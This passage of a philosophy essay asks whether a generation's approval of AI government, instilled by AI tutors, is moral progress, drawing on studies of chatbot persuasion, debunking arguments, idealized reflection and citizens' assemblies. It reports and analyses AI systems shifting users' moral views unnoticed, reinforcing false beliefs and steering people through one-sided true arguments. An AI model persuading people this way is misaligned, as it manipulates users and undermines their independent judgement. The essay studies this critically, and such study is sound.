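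Participants rated the persuading chatbot and the neutral one as about equally convincing and likeable. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The ratings are indirect evidence, but if the inference is right, Mira's assurance that she never felt pushed would do little to show that she wasn't.

They also measured how much punishment participants wanted. If reasons convince someone that an act is less wrong, we might expect her to want less punishment for it. But participants showed no significant change in the punishment they wanted for acts where the chatbot had argued for leniency. Where it had argued for strictness, they wanted significantly more punishment, but only at the two-week follow-up. This is weak evidence that the ratings changed without a matching change in related judgements. Teng and colleagues instead attribute the results to the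 chatbot's instructions, which mentioned only immorality, and to punishment being a partly separate kind of judgement.

### A cleaner version of the check

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the biggest of these problems by choosing the direction at random. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one to reason from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and one to reason from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best overall results. In their first study, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed all twenty with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more alone.

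Simply counting how often people accept harm would mix up two things, since someone may accept it because she cares about results or because harm doesn't bother her. The researchers therefore used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about more good than harm, so a deontologist rejects it and a utilitarian accepts it. In the other ten, a similar act would do too little good to be worth it, so both reject it. If *C* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the two theories conflict, and *A* is the share she rejects when they agree, the standard formulas are:

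- utilitarian inclination: *U* = *A* − *C*
- deontological inclination: *D* = *C* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both theories condemn and six of the ten on which they conflict has *U* = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86. She cares somewhat about results and a good deal about not doing harm.

Lyu and colleagues report the scores on a scale where zero is roughly the average across the study.

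| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination of people who talked to the deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian inclination of people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The chatbots moved people by nearly equal amounts, 0.83 and 0.84, toward either utilitarianism or deontology. The other inclination did not change significantly in either group. If we know only that a chatbot made a participant more utilitarian, we have learned nothing about whether utilitarianism is right, because she would probably have become more deontological by a similar amount if she had been randomly assigned to the other chatbot.

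Lyu and colleagues think the participants had internalised the arguments, since most of the effect remained two weeks later. They may be right, but the follow-up used the same twenty dilemmas, so the effect may have lasted partly because participants remembered their conclusions about particular cases.

The result also doesn't show that the participants ignored reasons. Philosophers have argued about deontology and utilitarianism for centuries, and both sides have good arguments. Someone who responds well to reasons but hears only one side of an evenly balanced question will move toward that side. The check would reveal more on a question with a settled answer. If a chatbot could bring people to accept slavery as easily as to reject it, we could be fairly sure that they were not responding to the merits of each position.

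In a second study, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 Americans about eleven new policies, after about two thirds of them had talked to one of the chatbots about the dilemmas. The chatbots were not meant to discuss policy, but the deontological one made people more deontological, which made them less willing to vote for each of the eleven, including abortion rights, restrictions on guns and compulsory vaccination. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that supporting a new policy can feel like taking part in a possible wrong, while leaving things alone does not. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect through people's utilitarian inclination. These findings are weaker evidence than the shifts in moral outlook themselves, because they are statistical estimates of how much influence passed through those shifts. Still, a tutor might affect how Mira votes on the handover without discussing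 AI government with her.

### What chose the direction

An influence that could move people's views equally well in either direction can still respond to reasons. A good mathematics teacher could probably persuade a class of eight-year-olds that seven eights are fifty-four, but she teaches them fifty-six because it is correct.

When an influence works equally well for either side, whether the change responded to reasons depends on how the side was chosen. The participant's own first rating determined the side in the Hong Kong experiment, and a random draw determined it in the study of the two moral theories. Neither has anything to do with which side is right. In Mira's case, the side depended on whoever decided what the tutors would teach. If they investigated AI government with an open mind, and would have had the tutors teach the opposite if it had turned out badly, Mira's approval could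 pass the transmission test, even though the tutors could have convinced her of anything. Her approval fails the test if they decided on commercial grounds, or if nobody decided and the tutors picked up a favourable view of AI in training.

An experimenter could reverse the tutoring, but finding out what its designers would have done in other circumstances is more like historical research. It would require documents such as drafts, test results and objections raised at the time. If a company had once changed what its tutors taught because a study contradicted it, that would be some evidence that the company responded to reasons.

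### Waiting for people to regret it

Most influences on people's values aren't part of any experiment, so researchers have to look for traces of them in ordinary life. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. To separate "genuine moral learning" from distortion, they had a language model apply written criteria to the conversations that seemed risky. Under these criteria, a change was learning if the user reflected on what the assistant had said, perhaps argued with it, and felt that the new view was their own. One sign of this was a user writing "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". A change was distortion only if the user had taken on a value from the assistant and later regretted it, felt uncomfortable with it or disowned it because of the assistant's influence.

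Sharma and colleagues found no cases of distorted values by this standard. They did find signs that users had adopted or hardened false beliefs in about 1 in 2,000 conversations, and had acted against their own values or judgement in about 1 in 5,500. They warn that some users' values may still have been distorted, because people may not notice a change for years, or may regret it but never return to the conversation to say so.

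A worse problem is that an influence that succeeds completely leaves no regret to find. Suppose an assistant pushes a hundred people toward some value. Ninety adopt it wholeheartedly, ten have doubts, and five of those ten later say they regret it. Under a rule that requires regret, there are five cases of harm. If the developers then make the assistant more persuasive, so that all hundred adopt the value wholeheartedly, there are none, even though the influence is stronger.

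The researchers didn't have to rely on users' feelings to identify false beliefs. They could count someone who thanked Claude for opening his eyes to a conspiracy, because the conspiracy was imaginary. Most users in this group kept believing and expressed no regret, so a rule that required regret would have missed them. For values, the researchers had no agreed list of false ones, so they had to use regret instead.

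Regret can also mislead in the other direction. A man who has come to think that his friends treat foreigners badly may lose those friends and wish he had never had the conversation that changed his mind, but the change may still have been an improvement.

Mira would do very well under this classification. She has thought about the handover, she can explain her view, it feels like her own, and she has no regrets. We would expect all of this if she had learned something, but also if the tutoring had worked perfectly.

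Sharma and colleagues relied mainly on a different measure, which has some promise here. They looked for conversations in which users handed their moral judgement to the assistant, whether or not this caused harm. Severe cases, such as a user who says that he trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance, made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. In the moderate and severe cases, nearly all users asked for moral verdicts and few pushed back. Someone could look for the same pattern in Mira's schooling by counting how often pupils disputed what their tutors told them. But pupils also rarely dispute a tutor who is right, so the count would need a comparison, such as how often they objected when a tutor deliberately gave them a poor argument.

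### True arguments, chosen for one side

A tutor can mislead a careful pupil without telling her anything false. Suppose ten considerations bear on the handover, five for it and five against, all true and equally strong. Mira starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the handover is a good idea. Each consideration in favour doubles the odds, and each one against halves them.

| What Mira hears | Calculation | Odds in favour |
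|---|---|---|
| All ten arguments | 2⁵ × (½)⁵ | 1 to 1 |
| The five in favour and two against | 2⁵ × (½)² | 8 to 1 |
| Only the five in favour | 2⁵ | 32 to 1 |

With only the favourable arguments, she ends up about 97% confident in something that deserves 50%. Adding a couple of objections for the sake of balance still leaves her at 89%. (The calculation assumes that the arguments are independent. If the five are really one argument in five different wordings, the odds should only be 2 to 1.)

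Mira's only mistake was to assume that her tutor would have told her about any serious objections. If she had known that it would give her five favourable arguments whatever the truth was, hearing them shouldn't have raised her confidence much. She would have had to estimate what was missing, as a juror would after hearing only the prosecution.

She can nonetheless pass a simple version of the retention test. If we show her that one of her five arguments is unsound, she drops it, and her odds fall from 32:1 to 16:1, as they should. We could test her on each argument in turn and find her reasonable every time. The fault lies in which arguments reached her, so testing her reasoning alone will never reveal it.

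The process we test therefore has to include whatever selected the arguments. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for where one process ends and another begins, which is an old difficulty for their account. Mira's thinking on its own responds to reasons, but the process made up of Mira and her tutor doesn't, because the tutor would have passed on the same five arguments even if there had been twenty on the other side. If the process also includes designers who weighed everything before deciding what the tutor should pass on, it might respond to reasons again. We want to know whether Mira's approval is evidence for the handover, so it makes sense to include everyone and everything that determined which arguments she heard.

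### When nobody is persuaded

Values can also spread through a population without any arguments. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model mathematically how this might happen. Strangers meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or exploits the other. In their example, two cooperators get 3 each, two exploiters get 1 each, and an exploiter who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Some people are selfish. Others, the conditional cooperators, get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, but they cooperate only if they think the stranger is at least 50% likely to cooperate too. Nobody can see which type a stranger is.

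Suppose that 40% of people are conditional cooperators. That is too few for them to risk cooperating, so everyone exploits everyone and gets a payoff of 1. Now suppose that people can let an AI system act for them, that one kind of system cannot exploit anybody, and that strangers can see who uses it. Conditional cooperators will cooperate with its users. In the model, 70% of conditional cooperators adopt this system, and some cooperation appears. But selfish people can also see who uses it, and they exploit those users. Conditional cooperators now get about 1.3 on average and selfish people about 2.1, counting only the payoffs and not the extra satisfaction.

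Conditional cooperators and selfish people are both better off than before, but the selfish have gained more, and in the model the preferences of those who do better become more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one in six, a level at which nobody has any use for the moral AI system. The system makes people behave better for a while, but the population becomes more selfish, even though no individual does. Ao and Wu find that if people can refuse to deal with strangers who use an unrestricted system, the decline may or may not happen, depending on which of several stable patterns of behaviour people settle into.

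This model has no data behind it, and its result depends on the assumption that material success makes preferences spread. But it describes a kind of change we would miss if we only looked for persuasion. Approval of AI government could spread the same way if people who were comfortable with AI did better at work and raised more children. They might all pass a retention test. The transmission test would detect the problem, because the value would have spread for as long as it brought material success, whether or not it was a good one.

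### Debunking and the earlier generation

Showing that a value came from a process indifferent to its merits is what philosophers call a debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You shouldn't conclude that the belief is false. You should conclude that you have no good reason to hold it, because the pill would have worked either way. (As it happens, one species of baobab is native to Australia.)

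Some philosophers make the same argument about evolution. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. If selection did not tend to favour true moral beliefs over false ones, our values are in the same position as the belief about baobabs. Dale and Saad distinguish local versions of the argument, which target particular values such as egoism or the wish for retribution, from global versions, which target all of morality.

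A global version can't help us judge the handover, because it applies to the grandmother as well. She may love self-rule partly because ancestors who let others dominate them left fewer children. If evolution discredits everything, it discredits both sides equally. Dale and Saad add that global arguments are arguably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up most of what we believe.

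A local argument about the AI tutors would apply to Mira but not to her grandmother, though someone could make a similar argument about the grandmother's schooling. She went to school in a democracy, and democracies teach children to value self-rule for much the same reason that monarchies teach them to love the king. To favour her view on these grounds, we would have to show that her influences responded to reasons better than Mira's did. Perhaps they did, because her newspapers had rivals that would print what they left out. We would have to check this, though someone of her generation could easily assume it.

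Debunking also has less force if moral truths depend on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad compare morality with etiquette. Nobody thinks our upbringing discredits our views about table manners, because the manners people grow up with make those views correct. If morality worked the same way, proof that tutors had caused Mira's approval wouldn't count against it. But most philosophers who tie morality to attitudes have a stricter standard in mind, such as the attitudes that would survive some process of correction.

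### Whether past progress would pass

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who has written about the abolition of slavery, thinks we can recognise moral progress when a change corrects a bias, even before we agree on which moral theory is right. Powerful people easily mistake what suits them for what is right, and slaveholders defended what they did with moral arguments. In her account, argument alone couldn't correct this bias. Enslaved people and their allies petitioned, protested, boycotted and rebelled, which forced others to take account of people they had been able to ignore. The resulting change in moral views is trustworthy because it came from correcting a known source of error.

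This usefully widens the test, because a rebellion isn't an argument but still gives people a reason to doubt that the enslaved are content. Applying Anderson's approach to the handover means asking who profits from a belief and whose objections go unheard. Mira can point out that human officials benefited from human rule, and her grandmother can reply that the companies behind the tutors profited from teaching children to trust AI. But they would disagree about whether preferring human rulers is itself a bias, and the approach can't settle that without an independent reason for calling it one.

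In their review, Rehren and Blunden warn against assuming that we know what caused past progress. They divide the case for moral reasoning into two arguments, one that reasoning is in general a powerful way of changing moral beliefs, and the other that it explains particular episodes of progress. They find good evidence for neither, and conclude that we don't know. Anderson relies less on reasoning than the people they criticise, but she too makes a claim about causes. Even if abolition followed the correction of a bias, economic interests or political accidents could account for much of why it happened.

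If they did, the turn against slavery might fail the test for responsiveness to reasons, but it would still have been an improvement. We have the case against slavery, so we don't need people's eventual opposition to it as evidence that it was wrong. Mira's generation is in a weaker position if it fails the same test. She could no longer point to her generation's approval as a sign that it had seen something her grandmother missed, and would have to win the argument about self-rule on its merits.

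## Testing whether careful reflection would endorse the change

On the test of idealized reflection, the change in values is progress if both generations would endorse it after reasoning without mistakes, with every relevant fact and all the time they wanted. We would learn less from Mira and her grandmother arguing about self-rule over dinner, because the better talker might win.

The test gives neither generation a veto, and people already do something similar when they wonder what they would think if they knew more or were less upset. But it works only if we can specify the improved conditions and both generations would reach the same verdict under them.

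### Whose views philosophers improve, and how

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, vividly imagines how everyone involved would feel, has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. On Firth's theory, an act is right if any such observer would approve of it. We wouldn't consult Mira or her grandmother about the handover, because both have a stake in it.

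Richard Brandt doubted that all ideal observers would agree. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona, whose children sometimes caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds died, and few adults objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why their attitude differed from his, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. Critics doubt that an outsider could rule out every such belief.

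Brandt's later theory started from each person's actual desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts available to the science of the day. If Mira wanted AI government only because she had learned to associate human rule with corruption, and the association was false, her wish should fade. If it survived, Brandt would count it as rational, even if her grandmother's opposite wish also survived.

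Peter Railton distinguishes a fully informed version of a person from the actual person, who needs advice. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton treats the informed Lonnie, who may not be thirsty himself, as an ideal adviser and asks what he would want for someone in the actual Lonnie's position.

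John Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, mainly improves how well a person's views fit together. She starts with judgements she makes calmly and confidently, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises one or the other when they conflict. In the wide version, she also considers rival theories and the arguments for them. Mira objects to rule by noblemen but supports AI rulers, though nobody can vote out either group. She would have to give up one of these views or find a principle that separates the cases. Rawls left open whether two people using his method would reach the same principles.

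In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied similar ideas to humanity as a whole. He proposed that an extremely powerful AI system should work out what people would want if four things were true of them, and aim for that.

- They *knew more*. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B.
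- They *thought faster*, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a much simpler plan after another week's thought.
- They *were more the people they wished they were*. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His improved wishes don't include the killing.
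- They *had grown up farther together*, so that they had influenced one another instead of each reflecting in a padded cell.

The system would act where people's improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky later wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the aim was to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and look for what had the most coherent support among them.

Yudkowsky also named three ways improved wishes can be hard to use. *Spread* means the wishes are unpredictable. Mira might end up for or against the handover depending on which book she read first. *Muddle* means the wishes conflict, as with someone who would refuse a banana if she had one and demand one if she didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as she is now. The grandmother would agree with a nearby conclusion as soon as she heard it, but a very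 distant one would make no sense to her.

He thought that distant and uncertain conclusions should count more as warnings than as instructions. If our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, we shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but we might avoid destroying the cheesecake that already exists. Within days he moved this rule out of the core of his proposal because it might make the initial design too hard to change. The rule still seems sensible for a judge of the handover, because wrongly approving it could do more lasting damage than wrongly asking to wait.

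### Three meanings of convergence

People who rely on idealized reflection usually hope that it converges. They may mean any of three things:

- each person's reflection eventually settles, so that further thought stops changing her mind
- people from the same culture end up agreeing with one another
- people who start with different values end up agreeing with one another

Only agreement between people who start with different values would help us judge the handover. If Mira and everyone else her age end up approving after reflection, we learn that her generation's approval is stable and shared, but thorough tutoring could have made it so.

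A small model shows how much this matters. Each generation has a number for how it weighs self-rule against the results of government. At −1 only self-rule matters, at +1 only results matter, and at 0 they matter equally. The earlier generation starts at 0.0 and the later one at 0.3. In each round of reflection, a generation moves 30% of the way toward a point of attraction, a view that more thought would leave unchanged.

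If there is only one point of attraction, the gap between the generations after *n* rounds is 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ, wherever the point lies. Now suppose there are two points, at −0.5 and 0.8, and each person moves toward the lower one if they start below 0.1 and toward the higher one if they start above it.

| Rounds | Gap, one point of attraction | Earlier generation, two points | Later generation, two points | Gap, two points |
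|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.210 | −0.150 | 0.450 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.050 | −0.416 | 0.716 | 1.132 |
| 10 | 0.008 | −0.486 | 0.786 | 1.272 |

With one point of attraction, the generations practically agree after ten rounds of reflection. With two points, they end up more than four times as far apart as they began, although neither has made a mistake. Each generation reaches a stable view and endorses it.

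The number of points of attraction also determines whether reflection can undo the effects of tutoring. Suppose that the later generation would have started reflecting at 0.05 without AI tutors, and that the tutors moved it to 0.15. With one point of attraction, ten rounds of reflection reduce this difference of 0.10 to less than 0.003. With two, the tutors have moved the generation across the boundary, so it approaches 0.8 instead of −0.5. Reflection then increases the tutors' effect from 0.10 to 1.3, and the generation would endorse the result after careful reflection.

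If the generations still disagree after careful reflection, the change fails the test, but that doesn't show it was drift. A change back to the grandmother's values would also fail, because Mira's generation wouldn't endorse it.

Yudkowsky saw this possibility and wrote that different satisfactory starting definitions of what people want might fall into "different self-consistent attractors". He was prepared to accept any of them that led to a good place to live. This may be reasonable for someone designing an AI system, but anyone judging the handover needs to know which of the two generations' values lead to such a place.

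A defender of the test can reply that full information includes information about the tutors. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. Mira might likewise drop her approval if she learned that her tutors would have recommended AI government whatever its merits. But someone who discovers that she took up the violin to please her mother may go on loving it, and Mira may go on approving of AI government.

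### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether full information makes sense as an ideal. Sobel pointed out that comparing two lives properly seems to require knowing what each is like from the inside. Mira experiences her life as she does partly because she has never known anything else. Her grandmother could spend a year under AI government, but her experience would differ from Mira's because she remembers elections.

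We might erase the adviser's memory before she experiences each life, then restore all the memories at the end. She would then have to compare the lives, and it's unclear why we should trust her reaction when she has just recovered the memories of a thousand of them. Sobel also worried that an adviser used to perfection might see our lives as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that we'd be better off dead.

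Rosati objects that people take in facts from a point of view, and their temperament and concerns affect what the facts mean to them. To appreciate everything that matters about the handover, Mira would need sensitivities and abilities she doesn't have. Once she had gained enough of them, it would be hard to say why the resulting person's opinion should carry any authority for Mira as she is now.

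Carlsmith illustrates this worry by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces around tiny mirrored machines to compute something that ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is kind of like happiness, though probably not conscious. He also says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or lost his way.

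Railton's distinction helps a little, because Lonnie's adviser doesn't have to resemble Lonnie or share his cravings, just as a doctor doesn't have to share a patient's fever. But patients trust doctors because they can see that people who follow medical advice tend to recover, and nobody has a record of how people fare when they follow galaxy-sized advisers.

A better reply is to idealize people less. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a "ghost" version of himself that can visit any place or time and watch how things would have gone if he had acted differently, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it more because he can understand it. For the handover, the ghost's view might be enough. The grandmother would need to see how people live under AI judges, and Mira would need to see what people did with self-rule when they had it, but neither would need to understand every possible mind.

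### Choosing the kind of reflection

Even modest improvements to the conditions of reflection need a justification, and David Enoch argued in 2005 that many people who use them don't have one. If we want to know the time, we ask someone with a good watch in good light because that person is more likely to get it right. A moral realist can justify ideal conditions in the same way, by arguing that well-informed and unbiased people are more likely to find the moral truth. But someone who thinks that values depend on our attitudes believes there is no separate truth to find. Enoch asked why she should prefer the attitudes people would have after calm reflection to those they have now.

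Sobel later answered that our desires are already aimed at things as they really are. When Lonnie wants milk because he thinks it will make him feel better, information about milk helps him see what he is choosing. This seems right for factual mistakes, but reflection has to do more than correct them. Mira may want both good government and a say in how she lives, and she can't work out from the facts alone how much of one to give up for the other.

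Someone therefore has to specify a procedure for settling such conflicts, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of choosing one.

If we try to choose a reflection procedure without consulting anyone's values, giving a person full information is the natural candidate. But it may not produce a single result, because the result could depend on the order in which she learns things, even if she eventually learns all of them. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it can predict that she would be glad to have read it. She still has to decide whether reading it belongs to ideal reflection or counts as brainwashing.

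We could let people use the procedure they actually favour. Mira might choose to reflect with an AI assistant, and her grandmother might choose a town meeting. But people can be torn about how to reflect, and they can choose badly. For example, someone could choose a procedure that protects all her present beliefs from challenge.

We could instead use the procedure people would favour after ideal reflection, but then we'd need to know which kind of ideal reflection to use. Requiring a procedure to approve of itself doesn't help, because almost any procedure could pass. If someone brainwashed Mira into caring only about paperclips, the brainwashing could also convince her that it had helped her see what matters.

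One of Carlsmith's readers suggested that a person take small steps and approve each one beforehand. This would probably prevent the worst accidents. But both generations in the two-point model could approve every small step they took and would still reach opposite conclusions.

Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to decide which of their possible selves to trust, and that these decisions partly create their values. He doesn't claim to have worked this view out fully. If he is right, the question of what Mira would think on reflection has an answer only for a particular kind of reflection, so a judge who uses the test has to say which kind and defend the choice.

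The choice between kinds of reflection may not always matter, though. Carlsmith points out that his possible idealized selves could disagree about a great deal and still almost all refuse to torture cats. If every reasonable kind of reflection led both generations to reject the handover, we wouldn't have to choose. A judge should therefore try several kinds, and have more confidence in a verdict if they all lead to it.

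### What the spread of liberal values shows

Since we can't observe ideal reflection, we can look instead at how values have changed over centuries of ordinary reflection. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends moral realism by arguing that societies have been converging on liberal values because those values are objectively correct. By liberal values he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. As evidence of this convergence, he points out that no country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards, that slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal everywhere, and that the murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.

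Huemer thinks it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes had moved attitudes to slavery, torture, women's suffrage and war toward the same coherent outlook. He grants that culture and genes shape much of what people believe about morality, and that better policing or greater wealth might explain any one of these changes. In his account, reformers with less biased moral intuitions than other people saw the truth first, and their views spread. If he is right, careful reflection tends to lead people to the same moral views, and humanity has been moving toward them.

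The philosopher Jeroen Hopster replies that the causes were related. Campaigners against racial and sexual inequality borrowed arguments from each other, and countries copied, pressured and negotiated with one another. Governments bargained over the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the United Nations and adopted it in 1948, influenced by a world war they had all lived through. Many of the same countries were also becoming richer, healthier and more industrial at about the same time.

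Hopster thinks the timing of abolition is especially hard for Huemer to explain. People had argued against slavery long before most countries abolished it. If the arguments worked by revealing a moral truth, we need to explain why they persuaded so few people for so long. Hopster draws on historical work suggesting that abolitionists succeeded once wage labour allowed economies to function without slaves.

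Hopster does give reasoning a role. People dislike treating similar cases differently, so someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat feels pressure to find a relevant difference or change her mind. This pressure can spread moral concern without anyone detecting an independent moral truth. But it doesn't determine whether she comes to reject factory farming or to accept dog fighting. Mira's comparison with noblemen has the same weakness, because consistency could just as well turn her against AI rulers.

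I find Hopster's account of the history more convincing, mostly because it explains the timing. The account doesn't show that reflection has several points of attraction, but it does make the trend toward liberal values poor evidence for a single one, because similar circumstances could have produced the trend.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion about the future. It examines whether people would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. It lists explanations for past moral convergence that give no reason to expect more. Liberal values may have spread because of who won the major wars, because they suit industrial economies, or because trading partners benefit from having similar morals. An economy that no longer needed human labour might favour different values.

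Present agreement is weak evidence too. People with very different ideals agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a new hospital. They would disagree much more if they had the technology to create the lives they considered best. People also adapt their morals to fit in. Under heavy pressure from the US government, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

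Forethought compares people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Mira and her grandmother are in this position. They agree about honest courts and good hospitals, which the AI government might provide, but they disagree about whether self-rule would still matter if it did.

Forethought's pessimism applies only partly here, because its question is much harder than ours. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future nearly as good as possible, and it thinks small differences could prevent this. Even two convinced utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best. A judge of the handover needs agreement on only one decision, and people who never agree about the best possible future could still agree that they shouldn't give up the power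 to dismiss their rulers.

Forethought also notes that people may not care what they would think after reflection. If you suspected that years of ethical thought would lead you to stop giving your partner's interests special weight, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Mira could likewise vote for the handover while accepting that her ideal self would oppose it. Her vote wouldn't make the handover right, but a judge who hoped to persuade her would need reasons she could appreciate now.

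### Reflection that people can actually do

A judge can give some members of the two generations better information and a few more days to think, though not full information or unlimited time. Political scientists have tried this with deliberative assemblies, in which a roughly representative group of citizens studies a question, hears from experts who disagree, and discusses it in small groups.

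In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas to spend a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and three other divisive issues. They surveyed the participants before and after, along with a comparison group who stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the most polarising proposals. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States, for example, fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less keen on some ambitious proposals from the left.

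These are large changes for one weekend, but the participants may mainly have learned facts about immigration and the economy. To find out whether their values changed too, the researchers would have had to hold the participants' factual beliefs constant. Anyone judging the handover should do the same.

Ireland used a citizens' assembly on abortion, where values were harder to avoid and the generations disagreed. In 1983, 67% of voters had supported a constitutional amendment that came to prohibit nearly all abortions. From late 2016, 99 citizens spent five weekends on the issue, and 64% of those voting recommended that abortion be lawful without restriction as to reasons. In the 2018 referendum, 66% voted to remove the amendment, though exit polls suggested that most voters over 65 wanted to keep it. The assembly's conclusion was close to the country's. But the test depends on whether older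 members moved toward younger ones, and the assembly's overall vote doesn't show this.

An assembly on the handover should therefore have equal numbers from each generation and report each generation's views separately. Each side should choose half of the experts and reading material, because organisers who chose everything could select only true arguments that favour one side, as Mira's tutor could. Members should vote in private, and again some months later, in case they agreed in the room out of politeness. It would also help to run several assemblies that hear the same evidence in different orders. If they reached opposite conclusions, we would have found some of the spread that Yudkowsky described.

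One meeting would not be enough, even if it went well. Suppose 80% of the later generation's members and 20% of the earlier generation's approve of the handover at the start, a gap of 60 points, and the first meeting reduces this to 42. The whole disagreement may be shrinking by 30% with each meeting, or 30 points of it may come from values that no discussion will change, while the other 30 come from misunderstandings and shrink by 60% with each meeting.

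| Meetings | Gap if all of it shrinks by 30% | Gap if half of it never shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 29 | 35 |
| 10 | 2 | 30 |

The judge can't distinguish the two from the first meeting. By the second, the predictions differ by about five points. A difference that small could easily go undetected in a small assembly, so she would need many participants or several more meetings. She would also need to start while there are still enough people of the grandmother's generation to fill half the seats.

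## Testing whether the new values survive contact with alternatives

In a mixed assembly, Mira might for the first time hear someone sincerely defend human rule. That meeting can be a separate test. If people have heard the strongest case for the old values from those who hold them and still keep the new ones, the new values have survived contact with alternatives. A judge can run this test on the two generations as they are.

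John Stuart Mill used the same idea to rank pleasures. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both would choose, and that the majority should decide if they disagree. He made a similar argument about opinions in *On Liberty* (1859), saying that people need to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers, who add refutations.

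Neither Mira nor her grandmother would qualify as a judge, because Mira knows the case for self-rule mainly from how AI systems describe it, and her grandmother knows AI government mainly as something she fears.

Experiencing one way of life can also leave a person unable to appreciate another. Mill noticed that some people who have enjoyed poetry and philosophy give them up for idleness. He replied that they had lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he called "a very tender plant", so their choice didn't count against his view. That may be true of some, but anyone can use the same reply to disqualify judges who disagree. The grandmother can say that AI tutors destroyed Mira's taste for self-rule, and Mira can say that decades of bad government left her grandmother unable to enjoy good government.

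Someone who has taken sugar in her tea for years finds tea bitter without it. After a few months without sugar, she finds sweet tea sickly. She has tried both, but her preference only reflects which one she is used to. We could test for habit by comparing people who tried two options in opposite orders. Some people might move from a town with human government to one run by AI, while others move the other way. If each group preferred the town it moved to, their preferences would mostly reflect habit. If both groups preferred the same town, habit would be a worse explanation.

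### Not hearing a view and distrusting the people who hold it

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two ways of being cut off from other views. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear certain voices because their sources leave them out, perhaps by accident. Someone who gets her news from friends who are all opera critics may miss news about rap or politics. In an echo chamber, people may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Members trust one another far more than they trust anyone else, and the beliefs they must share to belong include reasons for that distrust.

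Exposure to alternatives can burst a bubble, because the people inside have no particular reason to dismiss what they were missing, but it does much less to an echo chamber. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the odds that the handover is right at 4 to 1, and both hear the grandmother make an excellent case for self-rule. Anna, who had never heard one, thinks a case this good would be four times as likely to turn up if the handover were wrong, so her odds fall to 1 to 1. Ben has learned to see defenders of human rule as clever people protecting old privileges, who would be just as likely to have an impressive speech ready if they were wrong, so his odds stay at 4 to 1.

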